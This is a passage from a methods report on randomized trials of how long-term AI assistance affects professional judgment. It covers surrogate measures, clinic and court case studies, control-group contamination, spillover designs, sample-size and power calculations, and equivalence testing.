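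Testing everyone without AI in March would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because the nurses will use the assistant for nine more months and the March score can't capture any skill they lose in that time. Sigerson and colleagues list as an open problem the case where a lasting treatment has effects that don't pass entirely through the early measures.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another source of error, a hidden trait that can influence both the early and the late measure. Diligent nurses, for instance, may score well in both March and December, but software that raises everyone's March score doesn't make anyone more diligent. The index would overestimate the long-run benefit. It can even predict a benefit when the true effect is harmful, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

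Surrogates can work well in other settings. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers predicted a treatment's effect on 18-month revenue. After the first month, they could not distinguish the predicted effects from the effect on actual revenue. Predicting a nurse's later skill from an early test score is harder, partly because the score isn't part of that skill in the way that early revenue is part of the 18-month total.

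For AI assistance, it would be safer to estimate the relationship between early measures and long-run outcomes from earlier long trials that randomized access to AI. The workshop participants also preferred surrogates learned from experiments, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to provide them, and hospitals have run far fewer. Early measures can still help researchers decide which tools deserve a longer trial, though Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

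### Judges who went back to old habits

Some of the longest records of how people use algorithmic advice come from American courts. In 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. In a 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases, Megan Stevenson found that the law markedly changed how judges set bail, but that the change eroded as they returned to their previous habits. In a 2019 working paper on felony sentencing, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges appeared to use risk scores less over time. This decline doesn't appear in the abstract of the version published in 2024, so it deserves less weight than the Kentucky result.

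An evaluation of the Kentucky law after six months would have overstated its lasting effect. It isn't clear why the effect faded. Judges may have followed the scores at first because the law was new, or they may have learned to distrust them.

Under the law, judges also received a recommendation along with the score. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation to be lenient, apart from the score, increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the system had recommended leniency. If that protection came to seem weaker over time, judges could have returned to their old habits without changing their opinion of the scores.

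Decision quality doesn't necessarily fall when people use a tool less. In the sentencing study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. If following the scores didn't improve decisions, ignoring them may have done little harm.

### Kenyan clinicians who drew fewer alerts

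The effect seems to have grown in the Kenyan clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, the assistant with green, yellow and red signals. The first month was an induction period. Independent doctors then judged a sample of the records.

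During the induction period, the AI group made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the control group (95% confidence interval from 11.1% fewer to 3.0% more). In the following seven weeks, it made 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3%). The reductions in diagnostic and history-taking errors also grew, but the reduction in errors involving tests shrank slightly, from 13.8% to 10.3%. The effect on treatment errors plausibly grew between the two periods, but it may not have. Judging by the published intervals, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly 7% of the time if the effect had not changed.

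The alerts are better evidence that the clinicians changed. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. In the control group, it stayed between 45% and 50%, which Korom and colleagues could measure because the assistant also ran on that group's notes without showing clinicians the results. A change in the patients or in the threshold for a red signal should have affected both groups, so neither explains the gap well.

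Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as a training effect, in which clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. The same pattern appeared in alerts about the patient's history alone, which come early in a visit. But the AI assessed only what clinicians wrote. Missing vital signs could trigger a red signal, so some clinicians may have learned to record what the software checked for without changing how they treated patients. Clinicians also knew that the AI would check their notes, so even the first signal doesn't measure how they would work without it.

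The software and the support for clinicians changed along with the length of use. During the induction month, Penda adjusted the alerts and rebuilt parts of the software after finding that it responded too slowly in busy clinics. It then began coaching clinicians individually and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. At the start, both groups left a red signal unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. After these changes, the figure fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

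The study therefore can't separate the effect of experience with the tool from the effects of a better tool or better management. Staggering the start dates would have helped. If some clinicians had first received the assistant in March, when the faster software and the coaching were already in place, Penda could have compared them with colleagues who had used it since January.

### Four weeks without a comparison group

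Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people who judged whether news items were real or fake. They recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged some new items alone.

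Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may ultimately damage people's ability to detect misinformation.

The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting effects, because two weeks had passed since they last used the study's chatbot. Accuracy on those items fell by only 6.8 points between weeks 0 and 4, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the 8.5-point difference between the two declines could also be due to chance.

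All the participants used the AI, so the study can't show how people would have changed without it. The decline may have occurred because participants had grown bored by the third 40-minute session, or because the later items were harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain it and that a group without AI would have helped. Trattner also warns against treating the decline as an effect of AI use.

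The study also shows that a growing benefit is easy to misread. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 22.4 points in week 0 and 26.1 in week 4, and Rani and colleagues suggest that its influence may have become stronger. But the gain grew because people's accuracy before the discussion was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy after the discussion was also lower, by about three points.

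Participants also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often, in 20.9% of cases at the start and 28.5% by week 4, according to a count of key phrases. This could be growing reliance, but the researchers couldn't tell blind trust from learning that the chatbot was reliable. They had removed every item that the AI misclassified in their checks, so agreeing with it was usually right.

### When a better model arrives

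A more accurate model may lead people to put in less effort themselves, which could offset some of its benefit. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. He randomly gave them an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time, or no AI, and told them which quality of AI they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, who delegated more to theirs.

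The institute reports that recruiters with the 75% AI also made better decisions, but that part of the result is fragile. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the working paper that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only just statistically significant, and only after Dell'Acqua added further controls. The descriptions that recruiters read differed in tone as well as in the accuracy figure. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

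Even if the two groups were equally accurate, the recruiters got no visible benefit from ten extra percentage points of AI accuracy. They would have done much better by accepting everything the 85% AI recommended. Some of them put in less effort and still overruled it when it was right. The experiment compared different people at a single point in time, so it doesn't show what happens when the same people switch to a more accurate AI. They might keep checking its recommendations out of habit for months before they start to check less.

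Researchers planning a long trial have to decide whether to freeze one version of the model or let participants use whichever version is current. Freezing keeps the treatment the same for everyone throughout, so the effects of length of use are easier to study and other researchers can repeat the trial. But the supplier may withdraw the old version, and participants who have a better assistant on their phones may stop using the one in the study.

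The results may also be out of date by the time they are published. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for the 2025 study because more capable models weren't available yet or responded too slowly. When the researchers analysed the data, they used two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, to grade the clinicians' notes.

The hospital wants to know what will happen if it subscribes to the service for a year, and a study that lets the model change gives a closer answer to that question. But the result is an average over several versions, and a hospital that subscribes a year later will get different ones. People also find new uses for a tool as it improves. Chou and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose two-week experiment covers only routine debugging, but which users later adopt for moving code to new systems. Statistical adjustment cannot recover the effect on a task that was missing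 from the experiment.

For a study of lasting effects on judgment, a reasonable compromise is to let the model change at work but use one fixed version in the tests. If nurses see stored answers from that version at every session, any change in how they handle the advice must come from the nurses. They need to know which version they are seeing, because people used to a more accurate model may trust the old one too much. The final test is done without AI, so it doesn't depend on the version, but the researchers should still record when the model, its instructions or its alerts change.

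When an upgrade arrives, the hospital can keep a random group of nurses on the old version for another month or two. Comparing them with the other nurses shows how the upgrade affects decisions, including through any change in effort. Chou and colleagues describe an easier method: running the new version alongside the old one without showing nurses its output. This shows how much better the new model is, but not whether nurses will check it less.

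## Spillover: when one person's AI use affects another's decisions

Most of the comparisons described so far assume that one person's result does not depend on what anyone else was assigned. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference", and AI use at work easily violates it. For example, a hospital learns little from keeping some nurses on an old version of the assistant if they hear the new version's answers from a colleague at the next desk.

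Spillover is an effect of one person's AI access on another person's decisions. A nurse may repeat the assistant's advice to a colleague who doesn't have it, as officers in the Kenyan clinic trial could, or two nurses from different groups may decide a case together. Managers can cause spillover too. Suppose every nurse gets 80% of ordinary cases right and 60% of hard ones, with or without AI. If a manager trusts the AI group with more of the hard cases, so that they make up 50% of its work and 30% of the control group's, the AI group will average 70% and the control group 74%, and the AI will appear to do harm even though it had no effect on anyone's accuracy. Giving everyone the same test cases removes this distortion from the scores, though the AI group may still have learned something from a year of harder cases.

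Contamination occurs when people assigned to work without AI use it. A nurse in the control group can do this on her own, with a chatbot on her phone.

### What contamination does to an estimate

Suppose a year of AI use lowers anyone's unassisted score by six cases in 100. In the AI group 90% of nurses use AI, but so do 40% of the controls. The average falls by 5.4 cases in the AI group and by 2.4 in the control group, so the trial finds a loss of three cases, half the true effect:

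measured difference = (0.9 − 0.4) × 6 = 3

To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs a margin of error half as wide. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the trial needs 1/0.5² = 4 times as many people. If 200 nurses would have been enough had everyone followed their assignment, the hospital now needs 800.

The diluted figure is still useful because it shows the effect of a hospital providing an assistant to staff when 40% of them would have used some AI anyway. Many employers are in that position. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Most of the workers could also use other tools, such as ChatGPT, so the experiment estimates the effect of adding Copilot rather than the effect of having AI at all. It also measured work patterns,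 not decisions.

A professional body that wants to know whether AI use erodes judgment needs the undiluted effect. Dividing the measured loss of 3 by the difference in use, 0.5, recovers the loss of 6, as with randomized encouragement. But it also doubles the margin of error, so it doesn't make up for the missing 600 nurses.

It also requires a good measure of use. Suppose the 40% of controls who use AI do so only a quarter as often as the AI group, and the harm is proportional to use. The controls then lose 0.6 cases on average, and the trial finds a difference of 4.8. A researcher who counted everyone as either a user or a non-user would divide by 0.5 and report a loss of 9.6 cases, when the true loss is six. Controls may also be using a better or worse AI than the one in the trial.

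*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the intention-to-treat effect first and the adjusted effect as a check, using activity logs or screen recordings to track who used what. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* notes that contamination is usually lopsided, in which case it can exaggerate or shrink the estimated effect, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

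### How often people use AI when they shouldn't

Most of the evidence comes from paid online participants, and estimates of how many use AI vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what 250 people copied and pasted. The researchers flagged participants for suspected AI use if they copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted text at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI. On the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants from Prolific and 84% from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. Earlier studies they cite, which used other tasks and methods, mostly found rates between 20% and 45%.

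None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, so a trial that relies on asking people could miss most AI use. Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent it. They flagged none of the 50 people on Prolific whom they asked to agree not to use AI, compared with four of the 50 they had not asked, a difference that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

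*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, is consistent with this. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers in their data, about 31 had taken precautions when designing their studies.

AI use would be harder to police in a test of decisions than in a written survey, because a participant can photograph a case with her phone and click the answer a chatbot recommends without pasting any text. But hospital staff have more at stake than anonymous participants, and close supervision can keep contamination low.

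Trials from before the spread of chatbots offer a rough comparison. According to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, about one in eight controls in trials of complex mental health treatments typically received the treatment, usually because the same clinician treated both groups or because clinicians or patients talked to each other. The share would probably be higher in a year-long AI trial that trusts controls not to use AI, since a course of therapy is much harder to get than a chatbot.

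### Keeping a control group free of AI

Until recently, researchers could let control participants use the internet and ask them to avoid chatbots. That no longer works, because search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, include advice from people who have run trials with human participants. They suggest limiting which search engines and websites controls can use. They also warn that participants may use AI after hours or share what they learn, especially if they earn bonuses for good results. Since researchers can't prevent every breach, McCaslin and colleagues ask them to watch for breaches, for example by monitoring devices supplied by the study, and to report their precautions and any notable failures.

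*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much effort it takes to prevent spillover, although the trial measured laboratory skills rather than decisions. For eight weeks, 153 novices came to a laboratory for four hours a day and worked on laptops and phones that the researchers provided. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the 76 controls, who could read online forums but not post on them. Neither group could use email or messaging, the groups worked in separate rooms, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home. If participants answered the exit survey honestly, these precautions worked very well. Four controls reported occasional AI help, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

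A hospital couldn't run its wards like this for a year. It could block AI on work computers, log what gets through and regularly ask staff about use at home, but some people in the control group would still use AI. The hospital could also promise the control group access to the assistant once the trial ends. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests this as a matter of fairness, and the promise might make waiting easier.

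The hospital also has to decide whether the control group keeps access to ordinary web search. If it does, the trial compares the assistant with AI-assisted search rather than with work without AI, though AI-assisted search may be the realistic alternative.

The final test is much easier to protect than the year before it, because researchers can hold it in a supervised room without phones. Supervision matters because nurses who have come to depend on AI have the strongest reason to cheat, and their cheating would hide the loss the test is meant to measure.

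### Assigning whole workplaces

Assigning whole hospitals keeps most spillover within one group, and it is also the right design for studying what happens when everyone has AI. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* gives the parallel example of vaccine trials, where researchers may want to count the protection that vaccinated people give their neighbours.

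Assigning whole groups is often an inefficient way to prevent contamination. Suppose assigning whole hospitals doubles the number of nurses needed, because colleagues resemble each other, but keeps all controls from using AI. If 90% of the AI group uses the assistant, assigning individual nurses still takes fewer people as long as fewer than about 26% of controls use AI. In simulations, *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* found that individual assignment was usually more likely to detect an effect despite contamination, and that group assignment sometimes produced as much bias or more. Group assignment also doesn't stop nurses at control hospitals from opening a chatbot on their phones.

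### Randomizing workplaces and then people

Researchers who want to measure spillover can randomize twice. They first randomly assign each hospital a share of nurses who will get the assistant, such as none, half or all. In the hospitals assigned half, they then randomly choose which nurses get it. In 2008, the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined the effects that this two-stage design can estimate. Jiang, Imai and Malani (2020), in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects*, extended the method to more than two shares.

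Suppose all the nurses judge the same cases, those with the assistant using it, and average these scores out of 100:

| Share of nurses with the assistant | Nurses with it | Nurses without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| Half | 86 | 83 |
| All | 88 | – |

The direct effect is the difference a nurse's own access makes when her colleagues' access stays the same. In the half-equipped hospitals, it is three cases (86 minus 83). Spillover is the difference her colleagues' access makes when her own stays the same. Nurses without the assistant gain three cases when half their colleagues have it (83 minus 80), perhaps because they hear its advice. Nurses with the assistant gain two cases when everyone has it instead of half (88 minus 86), perhaps because they teach each other how to use it.

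Giving everyone the assistant therefore raises the average from 80 to 88. This gain of eight is the sum of the direct effect and the two spillovers. A trial that randomly assigned the assistant to half the nurses in every hospital would produce only the results in the middle row. It would show a gain of three, and managers might conclude that the assistant wasn't worth the money.

In the half-equipped hospitals, the average over all nurses is 84.5, which is 4.5 higher than in hospitals with no assistant. As *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out, an overall figure like this holds only for one way of assigning access. A manager couldn't use it to predict what would happen if a quarter of the staff had the assistant.

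The same comparison can uncover harm to unassisted skill. Suppose everyone takes a test without AI, and nurses in hospitals that never had the assistant get 84 cases right on average. In hospitals where half the nurses had the assistant, those who used it average 80, and those who didn't average 82 because they got used to asking colleagues who had it. Comparing the two groups within those hospitals suggests that using the assistant lowered nurses' scores by two cases, but the drop is four when users are compared with nurses in hospitals that never had it.

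Jiang and colleagues assume there is no spillover between workplaces, which would be false if nurses work shifts at several hospitals. They also assume that only the number of colleagues with AI matters, not which ones, but a senior nurse whom everyone consults probably spreads the assistant's advice much further than a new recruit. Researchers would have to defend both assumptions. If people in the control group borrow a colleague's login, the 83 in the table also mixes spillover with contamination. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021) extends the method to people who don't follow their assignment, but researchers would still need records of who used the assistant.

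The choice of shares also affects what a trial can measure. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a trial in India that offered health insurance to 90%, 70% or 50% of the eligible households in each of 436 villages. Comparing these villages shows whether having more insured neighbours changes a household's results, for instance by crowding the local hospital. But no village was at 0%, so the trial can't show how households would have fared if nobody nearby had received the offer. An AI trial that left out hospitals with no assistant would have the same gap.

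There is little evidence yet on how large these spillovers are for AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) examined whether workers took up Copilot more when more of their coworkers had a licence. The estimates tended to show that they did, but not all were clearly different from zero. They also concern use of the tool rather than decision quality.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

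Sometimes a group, such as a panel of doctors or a credit committee, makes the decision. AI can make each member more accurate but the group less accurate, because the members start making the same mistakes.

Suppose three doctors vote on whether a scan shows a tumour. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one doctor's mistake says nothing about whether the others will make it. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so the panel is right 89.6% of the time. Now give all three an AI that is right 85% of the time, and suppose they always follow it. In 1,000 scans:

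| Doctors who are right | Without AI | All following the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 512 | 850 |
| Two | 384 | 0 |
| One | 96 | 0 |
| None | 8 | 150 |
| Majority right | 896 | 850 |

With AI, each doctor's accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the panel's falls by 4.6. The panel also loses disagreement as a warning sign. Without AI, the doctors disagree on 480 scans, any of which could prompt a closer look. With AI, they agree on every scan, including the 150 they all get wrong.

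Real doctors don't follow AI every time, and their errors without it aren't fully independent, since they learned from the same textbooks. Both facts make the drop in the panel's accuracy smaller. If the three followed the AI on the same random half of scans and otherwise judged as before, each would be right 82.5% of the time and the panel 87.3%. The panel would still be less accurate than without AI, because the AI's 85% is below the panel's own 89.6%.

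The effect also depends on how many doctors have the AI. If only one follows it and its errors are independent of the other two doctors' errors, the panel is right 91.2% of the time, which is better than with no AI. If two follow it, they always outvote the third and accuracy falls to 85%. A trial that gave the AI to one doctor per panel would therefore show a benefit, but a wider rollout based on that result would make the panels worse.

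Xu and Malkin's survey offers a hint that AI makes people's answers more alike. The answers they flagged as AI-written resembled each other more closely than the others did, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35 on a scale where identical answers score 1, even though each covered more themes (a median of four against one). These were opinions about drones, so the similarity doesn't show that people made the same errors.

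In a trial of decision quality, researchers can check for shared errors with almost no extra work. If all the nurses judge the same 100 cases, the researchers can draw random trios from each group, take the majority answer for each case and compare how often the trios are right. They can also do this for the test without AI. If trios of nurses who spent the year with the assistant do worse than expected from their individual scores, the nurses may have learned the same mistakes from it.

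## How large a study must be

In the invented hospital trial, the assistant reduced the number of cases nurses got right by an estimated 2.8 in a hundred, but the confidence interval included zero. A trial with only 200 nurses can easily miss a loss that matters. Power is the chance that a study will produce a statistically significant result if there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time with no true effect.

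Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups. With the usual settings it becomes

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power target. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes about 392 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.45 takes about 78.

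Because the formula squares d, the choice of d affects the required sample size more than anything else in the calculation. Liu and colleagues found a gap of 0.45 in their first fraction experiment and 0.20 in their second. A researcher who planned on a gap of 0.45 would recruit 78 people per group. If the true gap is 0.20, that study has only a 24% chance of a significant result.

The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated probability, here 80%. With 100 nurses per group, it is 0.40 standard deviations, or 4.8 cases in a hundred. If the true loss were 2.8 cases in a hundred, the trial would miss it 62% of the time. It would need about 290 nurses per group to detect that loss with 80% power.

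Naqvi and colleagues report that effect sizes in health professional training depend heavily on what is being compared. Training compared with no training typically produces effects of 0.7 to 1.0, but two active methods often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3. Comparing a year of work with AI to a year without it is more like comparing two active methods, so researchers should probably plan for an effect of 0.2 or less. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group.

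Few studies come close to the size they need. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of their field in which the median study had 25 participants, and fewer than 1% of studies had 80% power to detect a small effect. Research on AI has similar problems. *It makes you think* (2025) tested prompts meant to provoke critical thinking about an AI's suggestions, with 12 people per condition. Its minimum detectable effect was 1.2, but the differences it observed on questionnaires were between 0.45 and 0.49.

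### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study that finds a significant effect usually overstates it. With 100 nurses per group, an estimate is significant only if it is larger than about 3.3 cases. If the true loss is 2.8 cases, every significant estimate of a loss is too large. On average, those estimates would be 4.5 cases, or 1.6 times the true loss. People who see only the significant results will think the harm is much greater than it is.

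Statistically significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the exaggeration gets worse as power falls. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives an example with a true effect of 0.20 and about 33 people per group, which yields 13% power. Only estimates above 0.49 or below −0.49 are significant, so any significant estimate either is at least about two and a half times the true effect or has the wrong sign.

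Power that low is common. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), van Zwet, Schwab and Senn analysed 23,747 medical trials and estimated that the median trial had 13% power to detect its treatment's true effect. At that power, a significant result exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Many of the researchers had planned their trials to detect a worthwhile benefit, and the treatment turned out to do less, so low power doesn't necessarily mean they miscalculated.

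Researchers who plan a follow-up study from an inflated estimate may also recruit too few people and then conclude that the effect failed to replicate, as Tanboga (2026) describes in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning from a pooled estimate or, if there is only one study, from the lower end of its confidence interval. Using the lower end isn't always practical. The interval in the second fraction experiment starts at 0.03, and detecting an effect that small would take about 17,400 people per group. It makes more sense to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision, which Naqvi and colleagues also advise.

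Some researchers want a stricter threshold for significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets it at 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, which raises the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.2 from 392 per group to 666. A study that adopts the stricter threshold without recruiting more people has less power, so any significant effect it finds will be more exaggerated.

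### When many results come from the same clinician

These formulas treat every result as independent, but one clinician's habits affect all of that clinician's patients, and nurses in one hospital share managers and training. Results within such clusters therefore tend to be similar. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in an outcome that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 when members of a cluster are no more alike than people from different clusters, and 1 when everyone in a cluster has the same result, in which case a cluster of 50 people provides no more information than one person.

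The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the sample a study needs. For clusters of m members each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Suppose a trial assigns whole hospitals, tests 20 nurses in each, and has an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the required sample rises from 392 nurses per group to about 765, or 39 hospitals per group. Naqvi and colleagues put the usual ICC for teaching programmes and clinical sites between 0.01 and 0.10.

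One person's decisions tend to resemble each other. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave each clinician four written cases and scored the quality of their decisions. The researchers chose a target of 250 participants after checking that power stayed above 80% for intraclass correlations from 0.1 to 0.4. With four cases per person, those values give design effects from 1.3 to 2.2. The smallest effect they planned to detect was an odds ratio of 1.8, or roughly d = 0.32.

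Patients' outcomes usually have a much lower ICC, because they depend so much on the patient. But bad outcomes are often rare, which raises the numbers in another way. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the formula is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group. If each clinician sees 90 patients and the intraclass correlation is 0.01, the design effect is 1.89, so each group needs about 20,400 patients and 227 clinicians.

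It is tempting to recruit fewer clinicians and follow more of each one's patients. The table shows what that would take:

| Clinicians per group | Patients per clinician | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37 | 14,800 |
| 227 | 90 | 20,400 |
| 150 | 254 | 38,100 |
| 120 | 885 | 106,200 |
| 110 | about 5,140 | about 566,000 |
| 100 | no number is enough | – |

More patients give a more precise estimate of each clinician's performance, but only more clinicians can reduce the chance differences between the clinicians in each group. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check on whether a study has enough clusters, which here are clinicians. The number of clusters per group must exceed the sample needed without clustering multiplied by the ICC. With a sample of 10,800 and an ICC of 0.01, that means more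 than 108 clinicians per group.

The Kenyan clinic trial had about 50 clinical officers per group, too few to reliably detect such a fall at this ICC, however many patients it enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006 and a minimum of 61 officers per group, so the trial also had too few officers under its own planning assumption.

Hemming and colleagues describe a real trial with the same limit. It was meant to test whether support workers could raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with only 20 midwifery teams per group. Recruiting 22 women per team would be enough if the ICC were 0.005, but if it were 0.07, no number of women would be enough, and the smallest increase the trial could detect with 80% power would be 12 percentage points.

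Both ICCs came from similar trials, so either was plausible, and a wrong guess can substantially reduce a trial's power. The treatment-failure trial's power would fall from 80% to 64% if its ICC turned out to be 0.02 instead of 0.01. The loss is greater with a few large clusters. In an example from *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, where the ICC is double the planned 0.005, power falls to 71% with five clusters per group but only to 78% with 20. Uneven caseloads also increase the number of patients needed. If the standard deviation of patients per clinician is 60% of the average, the number needed per group rises from 20,400 to about 23,900.

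### Outcomes that matter and outcomes a trial can detect

The outcomes people care about most are often the hardest to detect. Suppose AI reduces each of these by a quarter:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Needed per group, ignoring clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.1% | 0.075% | about 220,000 patients |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 10,800 patients |
| Wrong decision on a test case | 20% | 15% | about 900 decisions |

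The first two rows still understate how large a study must be, because better decisions only partly translate into better outcomes. If half of all treatment failures would happen whatever the clinician decided, making a quarter fewer mistakes would reduce the failure rate only from 2.0% to 1.75%. Detecting that difference would take about 46,000 patients per group.

Test cases avoid the problem because researchers can choose how many contain the rare condition. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, half of the 500 cases that radiologists read were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. This makes the test less realistic, since radiologists may search harder when half the scans show a tumour, and better decisions on test cases matter little if patients don't benefit.

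Agweyu and colleagues say that the best main outcome for a general-purpose AI in primary care is still an open question. In a study of judgment, researchers can base the sample size on the test decisions and use patients' outcomes only to check for large harms. They should then not claim that the trial showed any effect on patients.

### Sampling cases as well as people

A study's test cases are also a sample. The hospital cares about all the patients its nurses will see, not just the 100 in the December test. Suppose a year with the assistant lowers scores by 2.8 points on average, but the effect varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points. The effect may be large for chest pain and absent for sprained ankles. An unlucky choice of cases would give a misleading average effect, even if every nurse in the country took the test.

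The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. With n nurses per group who all judge the same k cases, and a standard deviation of 12 points between nurses, it is approximately

standard error = √(2 × 12²/n + 10²/k)

More nurses shrink only the first part. The 290 nurses per group calculated earlier are enough if the hospital cares only about these 100 cases. For conclusions about similar patients in general, the power is lower:

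| | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 290 nurses per group | 51% | 63% |
| 580 nurses per group | 63% | 80% |
| Unlimited nurses | 80% | 98% |

Statisticians call people and cases "crossed" when many people judge the same cases. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects*, a replication study in the psychology of language, cites the general result that statistical power levels off as researchers add participants unless the number of items grows too. Researchers can rotate sets of cases among the nurses in each group, so no nurse has to judge all 200.

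Medical imaging researchers have long dealt with this problem. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* distinguishes studies that generalize to other readers, to other cases or to both. It recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about both. With fewer, researchers should limit their conclusions to the readers they studied. Four is a very low minimum for a study of lasting effects, where each person experiences only one of the two conditions. The mammography study had 17 readers.

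Researchers planning a crossed study need to estimate how much of the variation comes from people, cases and differences in the effect itself. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to get these estimates from earlier data. Trattner recommends simulating the whole trial many times under several plausible assumptions, because no default sample size suits every set of cases.

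### Why "no significant difference" does not show that skills are safe

Suppose a trial with 100 nurses per group compares their unassisted scores after a year. Even if using an assistant had lowered nurses' scores by three cases in a hundred, the trial would find no significant difference more often than not. That finding would therefore not be enough for a supplier to claim that its assistant doesn't erode skill.

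Mistakes like this are common in published research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested only on a non-significant result. Agweyu and colleagues avoid the mistake, warning that the lack of observed differences in their trial is not evidence of equal safety. Calculating a study's power from its own result doesn't help because, as Tanboga explains, the calculation only restates the p-value. A study whose result is exactly at the 5% threshold therefore always appears to have 50% power.

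An equivalence test can show that any effect is probably too small to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest loss or gain they would care about. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other whether they rule out a gain that large. In a large study, the conditions are

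(difference + margin) / standard error ≥ 1.645

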